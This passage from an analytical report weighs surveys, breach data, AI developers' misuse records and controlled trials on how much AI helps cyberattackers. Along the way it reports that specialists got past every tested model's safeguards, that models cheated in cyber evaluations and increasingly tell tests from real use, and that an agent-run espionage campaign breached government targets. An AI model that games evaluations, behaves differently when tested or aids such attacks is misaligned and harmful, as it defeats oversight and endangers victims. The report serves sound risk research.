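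The opening line of Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) said that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials, which combined two halves of Verizon's sentence into a finding Verizon never made. CGTN reran the story the next day as *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026). The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) credited AI with helping hackers in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, copied this claim into the title of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), although the text described the 31% correctly. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* (2026) made a similar mistake. The error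 was avoidable, since Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported the finding accurately and left AI out of the headline.

A sponsor's sales interest explains only part of this. Verizon supplied the ambiguous phrase, but neither Reuters nor a national response team sells security products. Headlines about AI probably attract more attention than headlines about unpatched software.

Verizon's evidence about AI came from an analysis of accounts banned by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. That analysis was separate from the report's 31% figure. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026), a blog post published the same day as the report, distinguished the two and predicted that headlines would oversimplify the AI section. Anyone who relied on Hackread's headline for a risk assessment would mistake 31% for the share of breaches that involved AI.

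### SANS's 78%

Bromiley describes the SANS figure inconsistently within a single document. Several passages describe the 78% as "confirmed or suspected" attacks, of which 45 points were confirmed. In the pages addressed to security leaders, Bromiley drops this qualification, writing first of "the 78% already facing AI-enabled attacks" and then that adversarial AI is "already inside" 78% of organisations. "Inside" exaggerates further, because respondents reported attacks, and an attack stopped by a filter did not get inside the organisation.

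Bromiley was more careful about his own experience. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), he described one intrusion as only a suspected case of AI use because his team had recovered no proof. The intrusion began with a malicious software package, and within minutes the attacker went from exploring the network to spreading through it. The scripts had clear comments and step-by-step instructions, and the team thought AI had probably written them because of their structure and how quickly the attacker revised them.

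Most of the publicity kept the qualification "confirmed or suspected". The phrase appears in the SANS Institute's press release, in Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (2026) and on a sponsor's download page, Zenity's *Poisoned Wells and Pure Springs* (2026). Kiteworks, a data security vendor that isn't among the survey's 14 sponsors, was less careful. Its *2026 Survey* (2026), which ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration, describes under half of the attacks as "confirmed through forensic evidence", but SANS didn't report what evidence respondents had. "Under half" also understates the confirmed share, since 45 out of 78 is 58%.

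Another slip in the SANS report makes security leaders look complacent. A highlighted line contrasts the 95% of leaders who believe attackers are using AI with the 16% who have shifted priority to defending against it. Elsewhere Bromiley attributes the 95% to all respondents. The 16% comes from a separate group of 57 senior leaders, so it represents about nine people. SANS asked them whether their priority had moved towards using AI for defence, which 63% chose, or towards protecting against AI-enabled threats, which 16% chose. A leader who had bought AI tools to stop AI-enabled attacks could have given either answer. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* repeated the contrast.

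### Whether funding changes results

These documents show where a sponsor's interest can enter, but not how much it affects the figures. The most relevant research concerns threat reports, the technical accounts of attacks that security firms publish for free. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 such reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. They expected firms to favour novel attacks by well-known attackers on wealthy victims, because reports on these attacks advertise the firm's skill to customers who can pay, which human rights groups and other civil society organisations usually can't.

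Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main focus. When commercial reports attributed such attacks to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases, compared with 6 of 17 in the independent reports. One case study suggests that the company Trend Micro left out something it had found. Its report on a group known as Tropic Trooper listed the targets as government, healthcare, transport and technology organisations. The report's list of technical traces included a web domain with "tibetnews" in the name, which pointed to Tibetan targets, but the report didn't discuss it.

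The 13% alone doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks hit civil society. The independent centres can't supply that number because, as Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay acknowledge, they favour civil society cases. Security firms may also see few attacks on activists because few activists buy their software. The three researchers write that the available data don't allow a causal analysis.

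The study gives reason to suspect that survey sponsors are selective about what they cover and publish, though it has no data on questionnaires or AI. It describes a bias of omission. A survey sponsor with the same bias would publish its most striking results and leave out the dull ones, but the published percentages would still reflect what respondents answered. Sponsorship might also change the answers themselves. Researchers could test this by asking two random halves of a sample the same questions and naming the vendor to only one half. None of the six sponsors appears to have published such a test.

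### Other interests and awkward findings

Vendors and AI developers hold data that nobody else could collect. Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and shared some of the results with Verizon. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this work, since the analysis advertises its monitoring and evidence of limited misuse helps it sell its models. Verizon is not fully independent of Anthropic either. Reuters reported that Anthropic gave it and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, for defensive work. Even so, Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers to automate and scale up techniques that defenders could already detect, which gives customers little reason to buy a new kind of defence.

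Public alarm helps insurers sell cover against cyberattacks. But insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, so they have good reason to estimate it accurately for their own use.

Survey respondents may not share the sponsor's interests. A security manager gains nothing by making a supplier's product look necessary, and reporting many attacks can reflect badly on a manager whose job is to stop them. But managers and suppliers may both want a larger security budget. SecureWorld describes IBM's study as the one "that security teams quietly use to justify next year's budget", so some respondents may realise that a frightening result would help them.

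Some findings are awkward for the sponsors. In the SANS survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Several sponsors sell such tools, which makes these results more believable. The results are less awkward for SANS, because unreliable tools give the people who use them a good reason to get training.

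### The complaint about the British survey

Governments also have a stake in survey results, because voters may use them to judge government policies. *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) collects complaints from three companies about the British government's survey. Merlin Gillespie of Cybanetix argued that the survey measures the wrong things and "props up a cyber policy that doesn't fund resilience". He also objected that it "barely mentions" AI, although Microsoft says that attackers use AI at every stage.

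The critics proposed remedies close to what their companies sell. Jon Fielding of Apricorn, which makes encrypted storage devices, recommended keeping an encrypted backup offline. Dan Lattimer of Semperis, which sells tools for protecting and restoring login systems, recommended investing in identity recovery. Their advice could still be good, and Lattimer cited the relevant statistic that only 25% of businesses had a formal plan for responding to an incident.

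Gillespie is right that the survey can't show how many attacks involved AI, but few businesses could have supplied that number, because victims usually can't tell whether AI was used. The survey can still detect AI's effects without mentioning AI. A business that recognises an AI-written email as phishing is counted whether or not anyone notices the AI. If AI had brought phishing to many more businesses, the share affected should have risen, but the shares reporting phishing and ransomware were both lower than two years earlier.

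These figures could miss some kinds of uplift. They count businesses rather than attacks and include attempts that failed, so they could stay flat while attacks became more frequent or succeeded more often. Lattimer pointed to an increase in businesses that had lost revenue or share value after a breach or attack, which is closer to a measure of harm, though the increase may not be due to AI. The interviews also ended in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they can't be used to test Gillespie's concern about what he called "Mythos-class" technology.

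## What incident data and AI developers' records show

Incident investigators see the damage from an attack but rarely the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. AI developers can see those conversations only on their own models, and they rarely learn whether code an attacker copied from one worked. Both kinds of record are based on specific events rather than general impressions, so researchers can use them to check some of what practitioners say in surveys.

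### Verizon's breach data

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which over 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred organisations contributed cases, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Verizon counts an event as an incident only if it compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and as a breach only if somebody unauthorised definitely obtained data. A phishing email blocked by a filter is neither, though a survey respondent could truthfully report it as an attack. Verizon's figures are therefore a closer measure of harm than the surveys' figures.

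The organizations that contribute data to Verizon often can't tell how an attack worked, let alone whether AI helped. The second-largest category of attacker actions in the breach data is "Other", which holds hacking and malware that Verizon knows occurred but couldn't classify. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes missing details to a culture of secrecy and the difficulty of responding to incidents. Verizon's researchers also doubted whether a victim would notice an attacker's use of AI, and they turned to Anthropic for data.

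Anthropic supplied records of 793 attackers it had acted against for misusing Claude, and matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. For each technique the attackers had sought help with, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median was 55, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

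The method could hardly have revealed a completely new kind of attack, because it counts only techniques already in the catalogue. Verizon acknowledges this and explains that "rare" here means uncommon within the existing catalogue. A list of techniques also doesn't show how an attacker combines them. An attacker who uses 30 ordinary techniques over six months would look the same as one whose AI agent uses them all in a day.

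Familiar techniques can still do harm. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. If AI brings in more attackers who use old methods against unpatched systems, uplift could be large without any new techniques. Verizon's rarity measure is good evidence about whether AI has given attackers new methods, but it doesn't measure the number of attackers or how often they succeed.

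Verizon warned that its assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". Its researchers wrote a passage on AI tools that find software flaws in February 2026, then revised it in April because new models had made the subject much less theoretical. They advised companies to prepare for a large number of patches. The breach data end in October 2025, so they can't show whether the 2026 models have helped attackers.

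### The banned accounts behind Verizon's AI findings

Two weeks later, Anthropic published its own analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examined 832 accounts the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Verizon had received 11 months of this data, and Anthropic's report added a twelfth. Verizon's 793 attackers and Anthropic's 832 accounts are therefore largely the same cases, so agreement between the two reports isn't independent confirmation. Verizon calls its cases "unique threat actors", but one person can open several accounts and a gang can share one.

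Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. Guru and colleagues then kept only those with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. The results therefore cover only attackers who chose Claude, behaved suspiciously enough for Anthropic to notice, and left a detailed trail. A fraudster who asked for one polite email about an overdue invoice would probably have gone unnoticed. Long programming projects leave far more evidence, and 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

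Anthropic's researchers summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Malware development was the most common use, at 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The 67% can't be read as the share of all attackers using AI who use it to write malware, because of how Anthropic selected the accounts.

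Using many techniques used to be a sign of an experienced attacker. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people in the dataset used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This small difference is one of the more suggestive signs in either set of records that AI helps novices, but it is still weak evidence. A novice can get help with 16 techniques without being able to carry out an attack, and nobody measured how many techniques the same people would have tried without Claude.

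The study's main conclusion about risk depends on a score from 0 to 100. Guru and colleagues calculated it by adding ratings of the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. They added the ratings rather than multiplying them so that an account could still score highly with one part missing. For example, an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a self-spreading attack program would receive a substantial score despite having no harmful intent. They state that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

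Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. Verizon reports that under 1% of its 793 cases were high or critical, so nearly all of this change must have been from low to medium. Guru and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations more easily, but concede that better detection may have contributed. Claude also improved during the year, so its contribution to the score could have risen even if the same people kept making the same requests. The rise is good evidence that the misuse Anthropic detected became more worrying, but it doesn't show how much more damage anyone did.

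The kinds of help that attackers sought also changed. Observations of account discovery, in which an attacker looks for valid user accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These modest changes fit the idea that more of the attackers had already broken in. The average risk score was 56.4 for accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, compared with 46.8 overall. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, since Anthropic gives such activities a high risk weight.

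The number of techniques an attacker uses can be a poor measure of risk. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign by an espionage group it calls GTG-1002. The group used 30 techniques, no more than several of the low-risk accounts did. It received the maximum score of 100 because it had built software that let Claude carry out most of the operation, and it broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

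Anthropic could see what happened to those victims because the agent was running the attack, so the commands and their results passed through Claude. An attacker who only asks for code uses it elsewhere, where the developer can't see the results. If more attackers use agents on commercial services to run their operations, developers will see more outcomes.

### Other developers and criminal forums

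Google and OpenAI also publish accounts of how criminals and governments misuse their models. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) traces how these accounts changed. In 2024 both companies described attempts to use their chatbots for phishing, influence campaigns and fixing malware, mostly to save time. During 2025 Google found the first malware that called a language model while running. By May 2026 Google described an "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. IBM's threat researchers, who investigate attacks rather than run a public chatbot, concluded that AI had changed the speed, scale and accessibility of attacks but not their basic methods.

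These companies have different customers and different data, so their agreement that use is growing is stronger evidence than any single report. Their reports don't show how common misuse is, because each company chooses which cases to publish, and one that hires more investigators will find more misuse even if its users' behavior hasn't changed.

Criminal forums are another source of evidence, because members discuss what they want to buy and whether it works. Mengesha and colleagues note that Google saw an underground market for AI attack tools emerge in 2025. Sellers would probably not keep advertising without some customers, but an advertisement is poor evidence that a product works, and a seller can rename an ordinary chatbot. The security company Sophos read four forums in 2023 and found many members sceptical of AI. Models were much weaker then, so the members' scepticism may well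 have faded. Forums also over-represent people who need help or customers, since skilled gangs have little reason to discuss their methods where police and researchers can read them.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. Its report on 2025 was the first to count complaints that mention AI. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints mentioned AI, or 2.2%. Those complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in total losses, or 4.3%.

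IC3 applied the AI label only when the person complaining had mentioned AI, so the count depends on victims' ability to recognise AI, just as the surveys depend on respondents' ability to do so. The count's advantage over the surveys is that each complaint concerns a specific event and usually includes a sum of money. The table compares the losses PPC Land reports with IC3's totals for each type of crime.

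| Type of crime | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | about $13 million | $363 million | 3.6% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1.4% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
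| Technical support fraud | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. Only about 1% of reported losses from this fraud come from complaints that mention AI, even though voice cloning and AI-written email should both be useful for it.

The true figure is probably higher than $893 million, because few people can recognise an AI-written message and many don't even recognise the fraud. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% didn't know they were being defrauded. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as "a floor, not a ceiling", but some complaints that mentioned AI may not have involved a criminal who used it. A victim may have guessed wrongly, or may have mentioned AI because the fraudster was selling shares in a fictitious AI company.

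The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion in investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show this, because it would be the same size if fraudsters had used no AI in the remaining cases. The conclusion may be correct, but it needs other evidence about how investment fraudsters work.

The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the kind of fraud. Investment fraud made up 19% of the AI complaints but only about 7% of all complaints, and it has by far the highest average loss of any common type. Without it, the averages are about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for all complaints. Within investment fraud a larger gap remains, at about $145,000 against $118,000. Even this gap may not be caused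 by AI, because victims who lost more may have looked harder into how the fraud worked and so been more likely to mention AI.

There is no trend yet because 2025 was the first year of the count. Complaints about investment fraud as a whole rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, while the average loss fell from roughly $137,000 to $118,000. Fraudsters using chatbots to talk to more people at once could produce that pattern, but so could more people knowing where to complain.

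### How a monitoring question works

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework for problems like this one, where the count of incidents rises and nobody knows why. The count could rise because AI is doing more harm per use, because people are using it more, or because journalists and victims are reporting more. The framework first puts the question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count, and T is the timeframe.

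An analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, and compares

harm per exposure = number of harmful events / number of opportunities for harm

If the data are good, dividing incidents by the amount of use can reverse the impression given by a raw count. Recorded incidents of injury or property damage involving self-driving vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance driven more than tripled, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

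The framework sorts estimates into four tiers of evidence:

1. A direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the official crash reports.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts, where no usable figures exist.
4. Abstention, where the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. They asked how many of the firms targeted with AI-enabled attacks suffered a data breach as a result. They counted an attack as AI-enabled if the attacker used AI in any way. The two periods were the years ending in October 2024 and October 2025.

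The harm estimate failed because the data lacked details. Verizon's data contained 117 breaches at large financial firms in the first year and 50 in the second, but breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. About 70% of the sector's breaches in each year were at firms of unknown size, so the apparent fall at large firms could easily be a result of how firm sizes were recorded. The firms that contribute cases to Verizon also change from year to year. Nearly all the recorded incidents at large firms were breaches, probably because firms handled lesser incidents themselves and called in outside investigators only when they had to.

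No source separated breaches that involved AI from other breaches, so the team assumed that nearly every sophisticated attack on the sector now uses AI in some way. The assumption is reasonable under such a broad definition, but it means the team is counting all breaches, and that count would be the same if AI had made no difference to any of them.

Exposure, which should have been the number of AI-enabled attacks on these firms, including failed ones, was even harder to estimate because, as Mengesha and colleagues put it, "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". They estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 firms worldwide were large enough to qualify, but the number of possible targets is a poor substitute for the number of attacks. They thought that both AI use and total attacks had probably increased, but they could not quantify either and labelled the trend "unclassifiable".

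They were right to abstain, for reasons that also apply to the surveys. Rewriting Darktrace's statement about significant impact as a monitoring question would show that it has no time limit and doesn't cover how many attacks the organisation faced.

Even if the classification had succeeded, it would not have measured uplift. Harm per exposure here is the success rate of AI-enabled attacks, which could rise because firms' defences got worse. To measure uplift, an assessor would also need the success rate of comparable attacks without AI.

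Mengesha and colleagues came to the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes. They mention older research suggesting that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body or a consumer organisation, which would mean about 20 victims for each complaint. Multiplying the 4,356 investment complaints that mentioned AI by 20 gives about 87,000 victims in 2025. Doing the same with all complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with synthetic media, gives about 1.24 million victims. The estimates differ 14-fold only because they count different sets of complaints as involving AI.

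### Why few records do not mean few attacks

Public databases of AI incidents collect mainly news reports. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The totals differ partly because the databases work differently. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The OECD's monitor gathers articles automatically and may record one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

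An attack has to pass six stages to appear in such a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record of it, and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. Losses at each stage multiply. If half of the cases pass each one, the share that reaches the database is

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

At that rate, 50 separate attacks would have a 45% chance of leaving no entry. If 90% of cases passed each stage, about 53% would reach the database, and five attacks would have only about a 2% chance of leaving no entry. An empty record is therefore informative about accidents that regulators require companies to report, but almost uninformative about attacks that victims have reasons to hide and may not recognise as AI-enabled.

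A rising count doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are using AI more. If victims learned to recognise AI in every case instead of half of them, the number of entries would double with no change in attackers' behaviour. Entries also vary enormously in how many people were harmed. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries for 2025 that matched their question about deepfake investment scams, with estimates ranging from 23 to 970,166 people harmed.

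Breach data miss cases in similar ways. Verizon's report won't include an infection at a small company that wipes the computer and carries on, or an intrusion by a spy who is still undetected.

### The surveys and the records, claim by claim

| Threat | Survey result | Closest figure in the records | What the records support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 44% observed AI-generated phishing (Bromiley) | Phishing was in 16% of breaches, unchanged in a year (Verizon) | Attackers use AI for it, but it has not gained on other methods |
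| Deepfake fraud | 45% observed deepfakes (Bromiley) | 1% of business email compromise losses came with a mention of AI (PPC Land) | It happens, but is probably a small part of the losses |
| Malware | 87% agreed that AI was making it more sophisticated and successful (Darktrace) | 67% of selected banned accounts used AI for malware (Guru and colleagues) | AI use is common, while success is unknown |
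| Software flaws | 44% observed AI-assisted exploitation (Bromiley) | 31% of breaches began with one, up from 20% (Verizon) | The threat is growing, for reasons that may not include AI |

Practitioners are right that attackers use AI for phishing. In Anthropic's data, phishing made up 44% of the methods of entry that attackers sought help with. The records contain less evidence that AI has made phishing more effective against organisations. Verizon suggests that better English may not be enough to raise the success rate, and the British government's survey found no significant increase in the share of businesses that experienced phishing.

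However, phishing's flat 16% share of breaches is weaker evidence than Verizon implies. The report's total rose from 12,195 breaches to over 22,000, so 16% was about 1,950 breaches in one edition and more than 3,500 in the next. An unknown part of that growth comes from new contributors. Verizon's data still count against the idea that AI has made phishing more common relative to other ways into a company. They don't cover fraud against individuals, where Verizon accepts that success rates may have gone up.

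The surveys and the complaints differ on deepfakes by more than their units can easily explain. IBM's results imply that deepfakes played a part in roughly one in eight malicious breaches, while complaints the FBI labeled as involving AI account for about 1% of the money lost to business email compromise. Victims' failure to recognize AI-written emails can't explain the whole gap, because a company that discovers a fake call from its finance director has good reason to suspect a cloned voice. Some victims may have described such a call to the FBI without mentioning AI, which would have kept it out of the count. Even so, if deepfakes had caused a large part of these losses in 2025, complaints mentioning AI should have accounted for more than 1% of the money. Practitioners who worry about deepfakes may be right about the future, or about a few very large thefts.

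Practitioners may underestimate how often attackers use AI for malware. Only 19% of SANS's respondents had observed AI-generated malware, but victims can rarely tell whether AI wrote a program, and malware was attackers' most common use of AI in Anthropic's records. Verizon calls AI-augmented malware "a common occurrence" but doesn't give its share of breaches.

Darktrace's statement also covered sophistication and success. If sophistication means new techniques, Verizon's comparison with known malware offers little support for the claim. There are exceptions. Munera points out that Verizon's own review of the year includes VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days. Writing capable malware that quickly could matter a great deal even if all its techniques are old. None of these records shows whether AI-written malware succeeds more often than malware people wrote without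 AI.

Practitioners' sense of a worsening threat has the strongest support in data on software flaws. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose by 11 percentage points in a year, to 31%, and exploiting flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted methods of entry in Anthropic's data. The similarity of the two percentages is not meaningful, because Anthropic's figure is a share of requests to a chatbot rather than of breaches.

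Slower patching could explain much of the increase without AI. The median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to fix than the year before, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers may also have used AI to turn newly announced flaws into working attacks sooner, but Verizon's breach data can't separate that effect from slower patching. SANS's survey respondents could also have encountered attacks that no annual report yet covers, because SANS published its results in July 2026, nine months after the last breach in Verizon's data.

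The records leave out much of what practitioners deal with every day, including attacks that their defences stopped and the extra work of checking suspicious messages. A survey may be the only practical way to learn about these. The records also can't be used to determine whether AI raised the success rate of any of the four threats, because they don't count failed attempts.

Developers and investigators could narrow the gap by tracking the same attacks. Verizon and Anthropic compared overall patterns in two separate collections but did not match individual accounts to breaches. Anthropic already shares technical traces of attacks with partners in government and industry. If those partners reported what they found at the victims, researchers would have a set of attacks with known AI use and results, including failures. They could then calculate how often such attacks succeed, but to tell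 whether AI helped, they would still need a comparable group of attackers who had worked without it.

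## What red-team studies and controlled trials show

Because researchers can't control which criminals use AI, they give volunteers the same task and let only some of them use AI, or measure how much of the task a model can do by itself. These studies differ greatly in how directly they measure misuse uplift, and the table starts with the least direct design.

| Design | What it holds constant | What it leaves out |
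|---|---|---|
| Test of a model alone | The tasks, the scoring and the model's computing budget | The human user, and what an attacker could do without AI |
| Expert red-teaming without a comparison group | The model and the target | How the same experts would do without AI, and how ordinary attackers would do with it |
| Planning exercise with a comparison group | The task, the time allowed and, on average, participants' skill | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
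| Randomised trial of people doing the task | The same, but participants have to carry out the work | Motive, most defences, and anything that takes longer than the trial |

None of these designs includes people who want to cause harm, so none can show whether AI would lead more people to attempt a crime. Real attackers can also switch between several chatbots, which a trial of a single model doesn't allow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that recruiting truly representative participants is probably impossible and recommends recording each participant's characteristics so that researchers can learn how different people work with AI.

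### Tests of a model alone

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on hacking tasks of graded difficulty. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience.

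AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long each would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives the headline measure as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, within a fixed limit on the text it can process. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of about threefold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

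Judgements about what models can't do have gone out of date just as quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people (TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). That spring GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

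Scores like these can be too low or too high. A model's performance depends on how much computing power the test allows, and AISI once raised a model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the instructions and tools around it. But AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that exploits a loophole may not have the skill the test was meant to measure. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

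Even a perfectly accurate score would not measure uplift, because uplift also depends on what an attacker could do alone or with another model. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who lost access to a leading closed model might therefore lose only a few months of progress in AI capability.

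Murray and colleagues tried to estimate uplift by converting models' scores on two public hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, into changes in the factors that make up expected harm. The scores were measured, but the estimates used to convert them came mostly from a language model.

### Which stages of an attack are expensive

AI can make an attack much cheaper only if it helps with an expensive stage. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) looked for those stages for Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They listed typical attacks, drawing on data from real breaches and more than 12,000 recorded attempts by attackers to use AI. They then asked ten offensive-security experts at Google what it would cost to repeat 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign.

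The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. Each expert estimated ranges for the days of work and direct spending at every stage of two attacks. Seven attacks were each assessed by two experts, who could revise their figures after seeing each other's reasoning. The other six were each assessed by one expert, and a second commented anonymously. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

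| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building the malicious tool) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost about 36% less. Making installation free instead would cut the cost by about 3%. A high score on an installation test would therefore be less worrying than the same score on a weaponisation test, at least where attackers are limited mainly by cost.

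The estimates are rough. SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the actions-on-objectives stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The experts also worked from detailed descriptions of attacks that had succeeded, whereas the original attackers had to pay for failed attempts too. The estimates also assume a skilled specialist. A stage that takes a specialist a week may be impossible for a novice on any budget, so the largest uplift for novices could come from a stage with a low estimated cost in the table.

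In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including one of the 12 hardest, and they judged that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities. Those results are now out of date, but their criticism of other tests is less so. They pointed out that evaluators concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network.

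### Red-teaming and contests without a proper comparison

In one common kind of red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to give help that its developer meant to block. AISI's specialists have succeeded with every system they have tested. They needed ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards on biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a system released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. These exercises show how hard the help is to obtain, but not how much it would help someone who got it.

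Hacking contests add evidence about ordinary users. In a capture-the-flag contest, players solve security problems to find hidden pieces of text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 contestants in a 24-hour university event, all of whom had an AI assistant. Many contestants handed whole problems to the assistant as the contest went on, and vague prompts held them back more often than weaknesses in the model's reasoning did. The researchers also ran AI agents on the same 17 challenges without contestants. The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32.

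Everyone in the study had the assistant, so the results don't show how many points it added. The agents' results do suggest that the human user can limit how well the model performs, in which case a trial of people with chatbots could understate what the same model can do by itself. The contestants, however, expected less of AI and trusted it less after the event than before, and only 44% still planned to use it for security work.

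A comparison group doesn't help much if people choose their own group. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, reports that 73.3% of AI-assisted teams in one contest succeeded, compared with 46% of human-only teams. It doesn't mention assigning teams at random, so the AI-assisted teams may have been more skilled to begin with. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) compared one student using an AI hacking tool with 29 people who had attempted the same challenges, and sensibly ran no significance tests. The student was new to hacking but had about six years of experience running computer systems, so the study can't separate the tool's contribution from hers.

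### Planning exercises and written tests

The first planning exercises with a comparison group were about biology. In a well-known study from early 2024, RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only the internet. In another well-known study from the same period, OpenAI gave 100 people written tasks, and those with GPT-4 scored slightly but not significantly higher.

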